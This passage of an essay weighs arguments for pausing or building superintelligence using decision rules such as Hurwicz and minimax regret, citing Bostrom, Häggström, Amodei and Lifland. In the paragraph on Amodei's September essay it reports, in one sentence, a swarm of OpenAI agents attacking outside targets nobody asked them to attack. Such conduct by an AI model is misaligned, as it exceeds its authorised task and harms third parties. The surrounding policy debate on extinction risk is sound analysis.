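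Their view of the outcomes is closer to Bostrom's than one might expect. He notes that they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a presumably very long delay. Their attitude to uncertainty affects where they would stop. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) analyses the treaty they propose, which would ban activities that materially advance towards superintelligence because nobody knows at what point further progress would produce it. The analysis lists human extinction as the consequence of wrongly refusing to sign. Wrongly halting would mean forgoing the benefits and perhaps falling behind nations that did not comply. Comparing the consequences of two mistakes is closer to minimax regret than to the Hurwicz rule.

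Other people want to stop at much lower probabilities. Bostrom mentions the argument that even a one-in-ten chance of annihilation would justify an indefinite moratorium. If the risk is known to be 0.1, the index plays no part, because there is no range of probabilities to weight. Building is then worth 90 on the scale above and a perfectly safe pause is worth 80, so the argument depends on giving extinction a worse value, below −100.

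Bostrom's case for building superintelligence early holds even under very pessimistic probabilities because he counts the deaths that continue without it, about 170,000 a day, and does not count future generations. Giving extra weight to the worst-off shortens his timelines further, while discounting future years of life generally lengthens them. An opening note to the online post of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* warns that the paper leaves out other important factors, including the value of reducing existential risk for its own sake. A reply in the paper's discussion, apparently by Bostrom, adds that he would not argue that counting only existing people is the correct view. Häggström (2026), in *Full speed ahead*, nevertheless reads the paper as a case for rushing and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom's disclaimers fairly answer the charge that he endorses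 the conclusion, but they also limit how much the paper supports anyone who does.

According to Alberto, Trump refused to slow down because "whoever wins AI wins". On this view the danger is losing to China, so the worst outcome of a pause is far below 20 and may be as bad as the worst outcome of building. Some other opponents of a pause argue that the distant future is too unpredictable to justify giving up clear benefits without strong and specific evidence. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) similarly criticized people who called for extreme actions without the evidence to justify them. This is a disagreement about attitude to uncertainty, but the index doesn't capture it. The Hurwicz rule treats neither act as the default, and it counts a merely possible disaster against building just as it counts merely possible stagnation against pausing.

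Amodei's September essay argues for pacing AI development. He was convinced by AI starting to speed up the development of its own successors, and by an incident in July when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time for safety work. He says pacing does not mean halting, and he wants external evaluators inside each company, then coordination among democracies, then a global effort.

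In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the picture of AI as a roll of the dice with a fixed probability of disaster. He argues that the danger depends on how people build it, so the question is how to build as well as whether to. The tables above therefore need separate rows for careful and careless building. He also calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build first, the benefits are great, and he believes safe AI is possible. If a pause is infeasible, the act to evaluate is trying to pause, and its possible outcomes include a failed attempt in which only the more careful developers stop.

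Lifland agrees with much of this but reaches a different conclusion. He doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to make superintelligence safe, and thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China isn't nearly that long, so an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause first, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. He would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing the race. Amodei and Lifland could have the same index and value every outcome alike but still disagree about pausing, because they have different estimates of how quickly safety research reduces the danger and how likely a deal is.
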